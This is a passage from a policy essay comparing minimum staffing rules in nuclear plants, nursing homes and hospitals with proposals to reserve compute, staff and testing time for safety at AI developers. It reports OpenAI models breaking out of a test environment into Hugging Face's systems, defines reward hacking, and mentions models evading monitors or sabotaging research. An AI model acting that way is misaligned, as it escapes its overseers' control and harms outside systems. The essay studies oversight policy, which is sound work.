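The eCFR provisions on operation require the owner to maintain the staffing in the approved plan until the reactor has closed permanently and its fuel is out of the reactor vessel. Changes to the plan must go through a separate control procedure. The staffing level is therefore much easier to negotiate before the plant opens than afterwards, which seems right. But the first negotiation is risky because the applicant does the analysis and saves money for decades if the number is low. Reviewers should look hardest at what the crew would have to do if the automation failed.

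### A baseline that the operator must justify

Britain has no equivalent table for its nuclear sites. Instead, licence condition 36, printed in the *Licence condition handbook* (2017) from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the British regulator, requires the company that holds the site licence to provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources for safe operation. "Adequate" is open to interpretation, but the condition also requires the company to control any change to its organisation or resources that may affect safety.

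The company works out the structure, staffing and skills it needs and records them in a document called the nuclear baseline. According to ONR guidance, the baseline is the starting point for assessing changes and covers the full range of the company's business. It can therefore include maintenance electricians, emergency teams and safety analysts, none of whom appear in the American table.

Suppose a site has 20 electricians in its baseline and wants to manage with 17. Under condition 36, the change goes through these steps:

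1. The company classifies the change by its importance to safety.
2. It documents why the change is safe. A good case would name the work that the three electricians do, say who will take it over and show that those people have the time and the skills.
3. For the more important changes, it sends this case to ONR.
4. ONR can order the company to halt the change, and the company may not resume it without ONR's consent.

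This resembles what the U.S. Chemical Safety Board wanted for refineries after the Texas City explosion, but here a regulator can stop the cut. The manager has to make the case before the electricians leave, while keeping them is still cheap.

The company writes its own baseline, which is a weakness because an inspector has to understand the site well to know whether it needs 20 electricians or 25. The industry also publishes its own guide, the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), and ONR considers the forum's guidance consistent with its own. This is efficient, but it gives companies a large part in defining good practice.

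Repeated small cuts are another problem. A company with 100 posts that makes five successive cuts of 4%, each easy to justify, ends up with about 82. Whoever assesses the fifth cut should compare the resulting staffing level with the original baseline as well as the latest one, or nobody will examine the total loss of 18 posts.

A table works better when a few identifiable people must always be present, and a baseline works better when safety depends on many different jobs. A designer can set a fixed minimum for the control room and use a baseline for the rest of the site. Part 53 comes close to combining the two for operators, because the company proposes a number and the regulator then makes it binding.

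### The nursing-home floor that never took effect

About 1.2 million Americans live in nursing homes that take part in Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes for older and poorer people. For many years federal law has required these homes to have a registered nurse on duty for eight consecutive hours a day and "sufficient" nursing staff around the clock. CMS's *Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2024), a rule from the agency that runs both programmes, replaced much of this with numbers. A home would need a registered nurse on site 24 hours a day, and at least:

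- 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day in total
- 0.55 of those hours from registered nurses
- 2.45 of them from nurse aides, who do most of the washing, feeding and lifting

A home with 100 residents would need 348 hours of nursing care a day, or an average of 14.5 staff on duty. The remaining 0.48 hours per resident could come from any type of nursing staff, including licensed practical nurses, who have less training than registered nurses. In a home with fewer than 44 residents, the hourly minimum for registered nurses would come to less than 24 hours a day, so the round-the-clock requirement would be stricter.

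CMS based the minimums partly on a study it had commissioned. The study found that staffing was strongly associated with safety and quality starting at 3.30 total hours, 0.45 registered-nurse hours and 2.45 aide hours. It found no consistent association for practical nurses, and no generally accepted method of setting a minimum. CMS set the total and the registered-nurse hours somewhat above the study's thresholds. The minimums did not vary with how ill a home's residents were, although homes with sicker residents were supposed to exceed them.

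CMS expected more than 79% of homes to need more staff. It gave urban homes until May 2026 to meet the total staffing and round-the-clock requirements, and until May 2027 to meet the other two. Rural homes had until 2027 and 2029, respectively. A home could apply for an exemption if the local nursing workforce was at least 20% below the national average, but it also had to show that it was trying to hire, and it had to tell every resident how far its staffing fell below the minimum. Based on the workforce condition alone, more than 29% of homes, and 67% of rural ones, could have applied for an exemption from the registered-nurse requirements.

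CMS estimated that the rule would cost $43.0 billion over ten years, an average of $4.3 billion a year, or about $10 per resident per day. The accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen put the full annual cost of the proposed version at $6.8 billion, and LeadingAge, an association of care providers, put it at $7.1 billion. CMS calculated that both figures came to about $6.3 billion in 2021 dollars, which it used for its own estimate.

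Part of the gap came from how each side counted hours. CliftonLarsonAllen used daily data and found that nearly 80% of homes would have to hire registered nurses to provide round-the-clock cover, while CMS used averages and got 22%. A home with 30 registered-nurse hours on each weekday and nine on each weekend day averages 24 a day, but has no registered nurse on site for at least 15 hours every Saturday. CMS assumed that such a home would move nurses from weekdays to weekends. Moving nurses would be cheaper than hiring more, but they may not agree to it.

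Supporters of a floor thought CMS had overestimated the cost, because homes would dismiss practical nurses and hire cheaper aides. Some wanted a floor of 4.2 hours per resident. Supporters also argued that the homes had more money than they admitted, and CMS cited an Illinois study that found 63% of nursing homes' profits hidden in payments to companies related to their owners. Opponents replied that nurses were scarce, that public payment rates had not kept up with costs and that some homes would close. Others expected homes to pay for nurses by cutting other staff and activities such as bingo nights. CMS thought it could manage the shortage with exemptions and long deadlines, but it left payment rates out of the rule. It had promised $75 million to attract nurses to the homes, less than 2% of the rule's average annual cost.

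The courts struck down the floor before any of its deadlines arrived. On 7 April 2025 a federal judge in Texas overturned the round-the-clock requirement and the hourly minimums. According to KFF's *Texas Judge Overturns Controversial Nursing Facility Staffing Rule* (2025), the judge held that CMS still had to consider each home's nursing "needs" when it set a minimum. On 18 June a judge in Iowa reached the same result, finding that a general power to make health and safety rules was not "clear authorization to mandate rigid staffing requirements", as quoted in AHA's *Iowa district court vacates CMS minimum nurse staffing requirements* (2025). The AHA, which represents hospitals, had opposed the floor and called it "no solution at all" to the nursing shortage.

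Congress then barred CMS from enforcing the floor until 30 September 2034, in a law signed on 4 July 2025. In December the agency, by then under a different president, issued *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), which deleted the floor and restored the old eight-hour requirement from February 2026. The agency objected to "one-size-fits-all" minimums and gave particular weight to rural and tribal homes, which have trouble recruiting. It estimated that repeal would save $55.1 billion over ten years and cost Medicare $3.3 billion. The savings equal about 3.5% of the industry's revenue. They exceed the original estimate of $43.0 billion mainly because CMS used 2024 prices and a later ten-year period that includes less of the phase-in, so they are not evidence that the original estimate was wrong.

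The argument that homes could not recruit enough staff is strong for remote homes and much weaker for the rest. CMS calculated in 2024 that homes would need about 16,000 more registered nurses, or 0.5% of those employed nationally, although finding enough aides would have been harder. A wider rural exemption would have met most of this objection. It would not have resolved the legal challenge, because the judges ruled on the agency's powers rather than on whether 3.48 hours was a sensible minimum.

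The eight-hour minimum survived because Congress had written it into the Social Security Act. An agency that wants a lasting floor should therefore get the number, or at least a clear power to set one, into the statute. It should also be wary of long phase-ins. The delay was meant to protect access to care, but no home had yet had to meet the floor when it was challenged, so CMS could say in the repeal that nobody relied on it. Because CMS deleted the text instead of leaving it dormant, a future government would have to write a new rule even after 2034.

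### What California's hospitals did

California's minimum for nurse staffing raised staffing in hospitals where it was low, even though the state could not at first fine violators and could only demand a plan for correcting violations. A 1999 law led to limits on the number of patients per nurse from January 2004, and the limit on general medical and surgical wards became five. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) compared hospitals that had been over the limit with those that already met it. In 53 hospitals, the average before the law was more than six patients per nurse and had been rising. By 2005 and 2006 it had fallen sharply, while hospitals with the fewest patients per nurse changed little.

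Cook and colleagues found no matching gain in patient safety. Deaths after complications became less common both in hospitals that had to add nurses and in those that did not, and the first group did not improve more than the second. The study covered only bedsores and deaths after complications, so patients may have benefited in other ways. But the result is a reason for caution about basing minimum staffing levels on comparisons between sites, because hospitals with more nurses often have better equipment and management too.

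Nursing unions had feared that hospitals would dismiss support staff and give their work to nurses. *Staffing Changes Before and After Mandated Nurse-to-Patient Ratios in California's Hospitals* found no evident decrease in support staff. Most hospitals added registered nurses and agency nurses. California Healthline's *California Hospitals Added RNs in Response to Nurse Staffing Law* describes later research that also found no shift towards less-qualified nurses. But Working Nurse, a trade magazine, reports that many Californian nurses still find their wards stretched even when the hospital meets the ratio, for example when a nurse has five very sick patients and no clerk.

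### From people on duty to people on the payroll

A minimum staffing level usually specifies how many people must be on duty, but a budget covers employees, who take holidays and fall ill. Suppose a plant must keep two qualified people on duty at all hours. Employees work 12-hour shifts that overlap by half an hour at each handover, and each is paid for 40 hours a week.

| | Hours a year |
|---|---|
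| Two people, 24 hours a day, 365 days | 17,520 |
| Handovers, twice a day | 730 |
| **Total to cover** | **18,250** |
| One employee's paid hours | 2,080 |
| Less 30 days of leave and public holidays | −240 |
| Less 20 days of training | −160 |
| Less 5 days of sickness | −40 |
| **Hours one employee can cover** | **1,640** |

Dividing 18,250 by 1,640 gives 11.1, so the plant needs 12 employees. A manager who forgot leave, training, sickness and handovers would divide 17,520 by 2,080 and hire nine. If one post in ten is usually vacant or filled by a trainee who does not yet count toward the minimum, the plant needs 13 posts.

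Keeping one person on duty therefore costs about six salaries. On the same assumptions, a single-reactor plant needs 23 employees to keep four licensed operators on duty. A design that needs only two per shift saves about 11 salaries every year it runs, which is why reactor companies care so much about the number in the staffing plan.

An understaffed plant can still meet a minimum that counts only people on duty. A plant with nine employees, for example, can use overtime to put two on every shift for a while. A regulator could prevent this by also setting a minimum number of qualified employees on the payroll, in this case 12.

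### Signs of erosion

*Overtime* is usually the earliest sign. If the plant in the example has only ten qualified employees, they must cover another 1,850 hours a year, or about 15 extra shifts each. If one of them leaves, that more than doubles to about 32 extra shifts for each of the other nine, and tired staff are more likely to leave. A checker should ask for overtime per person, since a site-wide average can hide two people who work every weekend.

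A staffing plan can look healthy because it counts vacant posts. A chart with 13 posts may represent ten qualified people, one trainee and two vacancies. A list of names with the date each person qualified would show the difference. Outsiders need the same detail to interpret safety headcount at AI companies, which the next section covers.

*Less-qualified substitutes* are harder to prevent. CMS added the 3.48-hour total to its final rule partly because homes could count practical nurses towards it, making them less tempted to replace those nurses with aides. California goes further for psychiatric hospitals by regulating the mix of licences among their nursing staff. The head of one such hospital complained to Becker's Behavioral Health, in *Rebids, resignations and reshuffling*, that this limits best practice, and managers sometimes know better than a regulator which skills a ward needs.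 A minimum that leaves the mix open should at least come with a record of who worked each shift and what they were qualified to do.

Repeated exemptions can effectively remove a staffing minimum at one site while it stays in force everywhere else. The restored nursing-home rules allow waivers of some registered-nurse hours, and the government must renew certain of them every year. Annual renewal is an effective check only if someone reviews what the home has done since the last one. Homes also breach the minimum without a waiver. In 2018, about 7% failed to provide the required eight hours of registered nursing on at least 30 days. The 2024 rule would have denied exemptions to homes that had failed to submit staffing data or whose short staffing had recently put residents in immediate jeopardy. It would also have made exempt homes post a notice visible to visitors, which costs almost nothing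 and gives managers some reason not to apply again.

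## Reserving computing power and staff for safety at AI developers

Safety researchers at an AI company can do little without compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. To find out whether a new training method stops a large model from deceiving its users, a team may have to train one copy with the method and one without, then run both through thousands of tests. Others in the company nearly always want the same chips to serve paying customers or train the next product.

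Money doesn't quickly solve a shortage of computing power for safety work. Anthropic, one of the frontier developers that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its share offering on 26 October. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a lower figure but also describes access to compute as critical to the company's success. Such a company can easily pay fifty more safety researchers but may struggle to find chips for them.

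Some safety research, such as theoretical work or experiments on small models, needs very little compute. But a small model may lack the abilities that make a large one dangerous, so researchers eventually have to test the large one.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team with four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work.

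In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later in the text, it repeated the pledge, adding that it ran "over the next four years" and that the compute was for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

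The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's compute came from the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

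Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. But Leike had already complained publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for its allocation, which would mean the compute was not ring-fenced.

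In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that it was keeping its commitment to devote at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years. It added that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not just one team's.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this reply, since OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, which is narrower than "AI safety", and had described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on making models such as ChatGPT safer. Under the later description, OpenAI could relabel that existing work to count towards the 20% and add no compute.

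In April 2026, the New Yorker reported in an investigation summarised by Tech Brew that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. When a team gets older chips, its share of the company's chips can overstate its share of the compute. For example, if a company has 50 old chips and 50 new ones that each do three times as much work, ten old chips are 10% of its chips but only 5% of its compute.

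### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether its 20% pledge meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The phrase "compute we've secured" is also ambiguous because it could mean either an amount of computing or a set of chips that keep working year after year.

Suppose a company can use 100 units of compute in the first year and its total triples every year. The table shows what safety researchers would get under different readings of the pledge, with their share of that year's total in brackets.

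| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company total | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly at the end | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |
| A fifth of the original chips, all four years | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 20% of each year's total | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

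Researchers would get forty times as much compute under the last reading as under the first two. The words "to date" rule out that reading, though many people understood the pledge that way, because they limit the base to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. With a fixed base, safety's share of total compute shrinks as the company grows, even if nobody cuts the amount set aside.

If OpenAI may provide most of the compute at the end of the four years, nobody can prove a breach before that period ends in July 2027. Even the New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% would be consistent with this reading. But by then, the team that was supposed to use the compute will have been gone for three years.

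A reserve based on the company's current total compute would keep up with growth, but it would also shrink whenever the company lost compute. To prevent that, the rule could set the reserve at 20% of this year's total or last year's reserve, whichever is greater. If the total rose from 100 to 300 and then fell to 250, the reserve would rise from 20 to 60 and stay there instead of falling to 50. The rule should also measure compute by the work the chips can do, and require the company to provide it every quarter rather than all in the final year.

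### The cost of monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20% figure, this time for monitoring its models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model to produce output. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and paused some training, as the next section describes, after an incident in July. Models that it was testing for hacking skills had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company.

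The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity for every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

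OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a model with stronger hacking skills, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say how much of its total compute the monitoring covers.

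The share of a company's compute that goes to monitoring depends heavily on the missing figure, which is how much inference the company monitors. If the company has 1,000 units of compute and monitoring uses 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, monitoring 150 units of inference uses 30 units, or 3% of the total. Monitoring 500 units uses 100, or 10%.

Monitoring also serves a different purpose from research. It catches misbehavior by the current model, while research might make the next model less likely to misbehave. If a regulator required the company to use 10% of its compute for "safety", the 500 units assigned to monitoring would meet that requirement without any safety research. Research and monitoring therefore need separate minimums.

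A compute floor may not even suit monitoring, because a company with a more efficient detector would have to waste the saving, like the refinery with its cheaper drone inspections. A better rule would set how much activity the company must monitor and what share of planted test incidents its system must catch. A company that bears the cost of monitoring itself would still have a reason to do less, and OpenAI told reporters it would not pass the cost on to customers. Planted incidents can't measure research, so a compute floor is easier to justify there, despite some waste.

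OpenAI also used a simpler method when it moved its research to more secure computing environments after the Hugging Face incident, putting safety and alignment work first in the queue. This priority has little effect on other work when there is plenty of capacity, but it matters a great deal during a shortage. A queue is easy to reorder, so a company that relied on one would still need a rule about who may change it.

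### Proposals for a compute floor

In 2024, AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. This minimum applied to spending, and someone would still have had to decide which projects counted toward it.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a more detailed plan, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It mainly aims to slow the development of dangerous AI, partly by reserving compute for safety. The American government would require each frontier developer to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve outside users and at least 25% for safety work that it publishes. This would leave the developer at most 5% for making its models more capable.

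Serving outside users earns money, so the plan costs a company less than one might expect from the small remainder. The 70% floor is also much easier to check than the purpose of a research project. But a developer could get around it by selling cheap access to a friendly company that did AI research on its behalf, so auditors would have to check who the largest customers were.

Lifland and colleagues would start the safety floor at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it to improve their models' capabilities. The government would raise it to something like 25% only once it was producing safety results without advancing capabilities too much. They recommend a pilot with a floor of 5% to 20%, partly to work out which results companies should have to publish.

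The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that policymakers decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and talent from that research to serving users and building applications, or to making the research safer and society more resilient.

Reserving compute for safety only once a company crosses a risk threshold costs the company nothing while the risk is low. But someone has to decide that the threshold has been crossed, probably when the company has the most to lose, much as a project team might have to decide near a deadline whether the remaining testing time is enough. A company with a tiny safety team also couldn't make good use of a quarter of its compute immediately, because it would need time to hire people and design experiments. A small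 permanent minimum that increases automatically at the threshold would keep a team ready to use the extra compute.

Lifland and colleagues regard fixed shares as second best. They would prefer outside assessors to estimate each company's risk and the government to set a limit, which would reward companies for choosing safer but more expensive designs. They concede that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Both are harder to do with a compute share that applies equally to every company.

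### Publication as a test of safety work

A floor for safety research needs some way to decide what counts, and many projects could count as either safety or product development. One example is work to prevent reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers intended, such as by faking the results of a software test. A method that prevents this makes the model safer, but also makes it a better programmer that customers will pay more for. An auditor who tried to classify the project by its purpose would have to guess at the company's motives.

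People also disagree about what safety should include, and an auditor can't settle that by looking at computer logs. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog, for example, wanted the safety allocation to cover research into whether AI systems can suffer.

Lifland and colleagues avoid most of these decisions by asking whether the company published the work. By default, the company would have to publish the results of everything it ran on the reserved compute. It would also have to publish the code, with exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. If it used the reserve to improve its products, it would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

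An audit of a company with 1,000 units and a 25% floor might work like this:

1. The auditors use data-centre and cloud records to check that the total really is 1,000 units.
2. They examine the logs of the jobs that ran on the 250 reserved units.
3. They match those jobs to published results. If the results account for 230 units, the company has to explain the other 20.
4. If researchers have asked to withhold something, the auditors look at the full records and decide, making sure that the company still publishes any progress in capabilities.

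The last step still requires the auditors to recognise progress in capabilities, but only in the work that researchers want to keep secret. Under Lifland and colleagues' alternative, which doesn't require publication, auditors would have to verify that all the reserved compute went to safety research. They would also estimate how much the company could gain from any insights into capabilities, and the floor would change accordingly.

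Compulsory publication could make the research less useful. A company that has to publish its experiments may not want to run them on its newest models and code, so safety researchers would study older systems with different faults. Lifland and colleagues allow redactions for this reason. But each redaction in effect waives the publication requirement, and an auditor should track how much compute it covers, because one large redaction might cover half the reserve while ten small ones cover only 2%.

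Some results are also too dangerous to publish. If a team finds a way for a model to evade its monitors, publishing it could help others do the same. Publication also spreads any capability improvements to companies outside the United States, which the floor would not bind. Lifland and colleagues assumed in modelling their plan that the 25% of compute reserved for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capabilities research. The company would then have the equivalent of 10% instead of 5%.

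One argument for much more openness is the subtitle of the essay *Total research transparency would be nice*: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". In it, Lifland and colleagues support publishing all AI research as part of an international agreement but find it less attractive for the United States to do alone. For dangerous safety research, a reasonable compromise would be to let auditors and a few vetted outside researchers read the results. The rule could also limit such work to, say, a fifth of the reserve, so that developers did not routinely meet the floor with secret research.

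A company could still comply while using the reserve for worthless work, such as running the same tests on the same model thousands of times and publishing the results. Publication would at least let outsiders notice. Letting a panel of outside researchers choose the experiments for part of the reserve would be a stronger protection, because they would have no reason to waste it.

The competitive argument for publication is also incomplete, because companies can profit from capabilities research without gaining on one another. If three companies each use their 250 reserved units for capabilities research and publish everything, each can draw on 750 units' worth of results, so all their models improve and they can all sell more. Auditors would therefore have to look for capabilities research even if every company published on time.

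All of this requires auditors who can see a company's internal records. Another comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had voluntarily given METR employee-level access, but the commenter worried that a company could cooperate while the findings required little of it, then restrict access once an audit threatened to limit training. A later section discusses legal duties that would prevent this.

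### Moving people to safety work

Companies can also move staff. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and announced a large transfer of staff. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), reinforcement learning and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In recent months, it had already moved dozens of others from those teams indefinitely.

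In the ten-week example, managers did the opposite and took testers away to finish the building work. Moving existing engineers has an advantage over hiring, because they already know how Anthropic trains and runs its models. Each move also leaves one fewer engineer working on the next model, which may slow the work that creates the risks.

But Anthropic's management decided on the transfer and could reverse it, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum number of safety staff. Its size is also hard to judge without knowing how many people worked on safety before and how many remained on the other teams. Some of the engineers may need months to become useful in a new field. An outsider would learn more from a dated list of roles showing who was still doing safety work a year later.

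The new researchers will need compute too. If 100 safety researchers share 20 units of compute, each has 0.2 units on average. If another 100 join and the compute stays the same, the average falls to 0.1 units, and experiments that need more will have to wait longer. A company could avoid this by transferring each engineer's share of compute when it moves the engineer to safety work.

A headcount floor will become less useful as AI does more of the research. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and must keep at least 200 of them on safety. Each safety researcher has enough compute to run five AI agents, while each of the other 800 researchers has enough to run 50. If one agent does as much work as one person, safety has the equivalent of 1,200 workers and the rest of research has 40,800. The company meets its 20% floor, but safety gets less than 3% of the research effort. A compute floor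 would detect this imbalance, because the agents run on compute.

The example assumes that agents can replace people equally well in both kinds of work, which may be wrong. Safety researchers also have to check whether the agents are trustworthy, and a company that leaves this to other agents may miss a fault that all of them share. So there is still a case for keeping a minimum number of people who can understand the results and have the authority to reject them.

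Some jobs also require people to be available at all hours, and for these a minimum staffing level makes as much sense as it does in a reactor control room. OpenAI's 30-minute limit is only useful if someone can respond to an alert at any time. Under the assumptions used earlier for plant operators, a company would need about 17 employees to keep one qualified person from each of the safety, security and research teams on duty around the clock. On-call staff who sleep at home would cost less, but logging in would use up part of their 30 minutes.

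### What companies disclose

Public figures for safety resources are hard to compare. The New Yorker's 1% to 2% was for one team, OpenAI's 20% is a share of an unknown amount of monitored compute, and Anthropic's 100 employees are an unknown share of its staff. Share-offering documents may contain better figures, because investors can sue over misleading statements in them. But a company about to sell shares wants to look like a normal business. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

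Mowshowitz also read the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. About a month later, the company delayed its next large training run on its own. A company's general statements about safety are therefore a poor guide to what it will do.

A useful disclosure would list research, monitoring and staff separately and compare them with the year before. These figures are invented:

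| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 300 units | 900 units |
| Safety research | 15 units (5%) | 27 units (3%) |
| Monitoring | 6 units (2%) | 45 units (5%) |
| Extra compute that safety teams requested | 6 units | 20 units |
| Extra compute that they received | 5 units | 4 units |
| Safety researchers | 120 | 180 |

This company could truthfully announce that it had hired 60 more safety researchers, more than tripled its compute for safety, and raised safety's share of compute from 7% to 8%. But the share for safety research fell from 5% to 3%, and managers went from granting most of the safety teams' requests for extra compute to refusing 80% of them. OpenAI's safety researchers were getting similar refusals months before the Superalignment team closed, but outsiders learned of them only afterwards.

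## Minimum testing and waiting periods for AI models

Safety staff with plenty of compute still need time to examine a new model before anyone relies on it. A company can reserve that time at three points, which guard against different dangers:

- *Before release.* Evaluators test the model before customers can use it. This guards mainly against misuse, such as a customer using the model to break into other people's computers, and against faults that would reach millions of users at once.
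- *Before internal use.* Employees may test the model but not put it to work. This guards against a model that damages the company's own systems or uses them to get out.
- *Before AI research.* The company may not use the model to improve its successors. This guards against runaway speed, because a better model speeds up research, which produces a still better model sooner and leaves people less time to notice problems. As Lifland and colleagues point out, it also delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

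A minimum testing or waiting period at one stage does little to reduce risk at the others. A company can test a model for three months before release while letting its own engineers use it from the first day. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still internal to OpenAI, so more time before release would not have prevented the incident. A ban on internal use might not have prevented it either, because the break-in happened during a test, and any such ban has to allow testing.

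### Testing before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with a model due out that spring. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

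That reply has some merit, because a company can copy a model far more cheaply than an engine. If it runs a test 10,000 times in a day and sees no dangerous action, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 3 in 10,000. But at that rate, agents that carry out a million tasks a day could still take 300 dangerous actions a day, and the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests. Extra copies also can't shorten the test needed to catch an agent that goes wrong only after three weeks on one project, and they don't replace the people who use one set of results to design the next test.

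In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give their evaluation teams adequate time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most systemic risks (dangers on a very large scale) and most evaluation methods.

The Code gives 20 business days as an example, not a fixed minimum. A company that allowed eight days for a small update could argue that eight were adequate, and it might well be right. It could also make that argument about a major new model shortly before launch, and the Code has no fixed limit, like the 30 minutes of reserve fuel in an airliner, to rule that out. The example is still useful to an evaluator, who can ask why four days are enough when the Code suggests 20. Twenty business days, or four weeks, is about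 half the time that GPT-4's testers needed to find some of its dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic has tied release to a condition instead of a fixed waiting period. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company paused general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A condition suits the danger better than a fixed period, since the measures might take two weeks or six months. But Anthropic itself judges when they are good enough, and it loses sales while it waits. As the pause goes on, the company's internal models may also get further ahead of any that outsiders have seen.

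### OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 because of the Hugging Face incident and its then-unreleased model, Astra. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model. "Critical" is a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet this threshold.

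Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened and tested its research environments. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, though smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI paused training again in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

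The August pause was more like grounding an aircraft type after an accident than carrying reserve fuel, because nobody had set aside the two weeks beforehand. OpenAI alone decided how long the pause would last.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had prompted it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which gives the main aims as better alignment and security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It makes sense to do the security work before training because a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist, even before the model is released.

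Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that a false claim this public would prompt a whistleblower to come forward. The announcement can't settle whether Anthropic changed its plans, but most of the question could be answered by comparing a record of how it used its chips in November and December with the plan from before the decision.

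Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, which Amodei calls an experiment. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not apply it to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Employees could apparently still use the model for other internal work from the first day, such as writing product code or managing the company's computers. The commitment doesn't require anyone to test the model.

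### The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei also wants American law to require a longer wait (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. During that time, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of future models. Researchers could still use the new model for safety work from the first day, such as looking for faults in it or improving monitoring.

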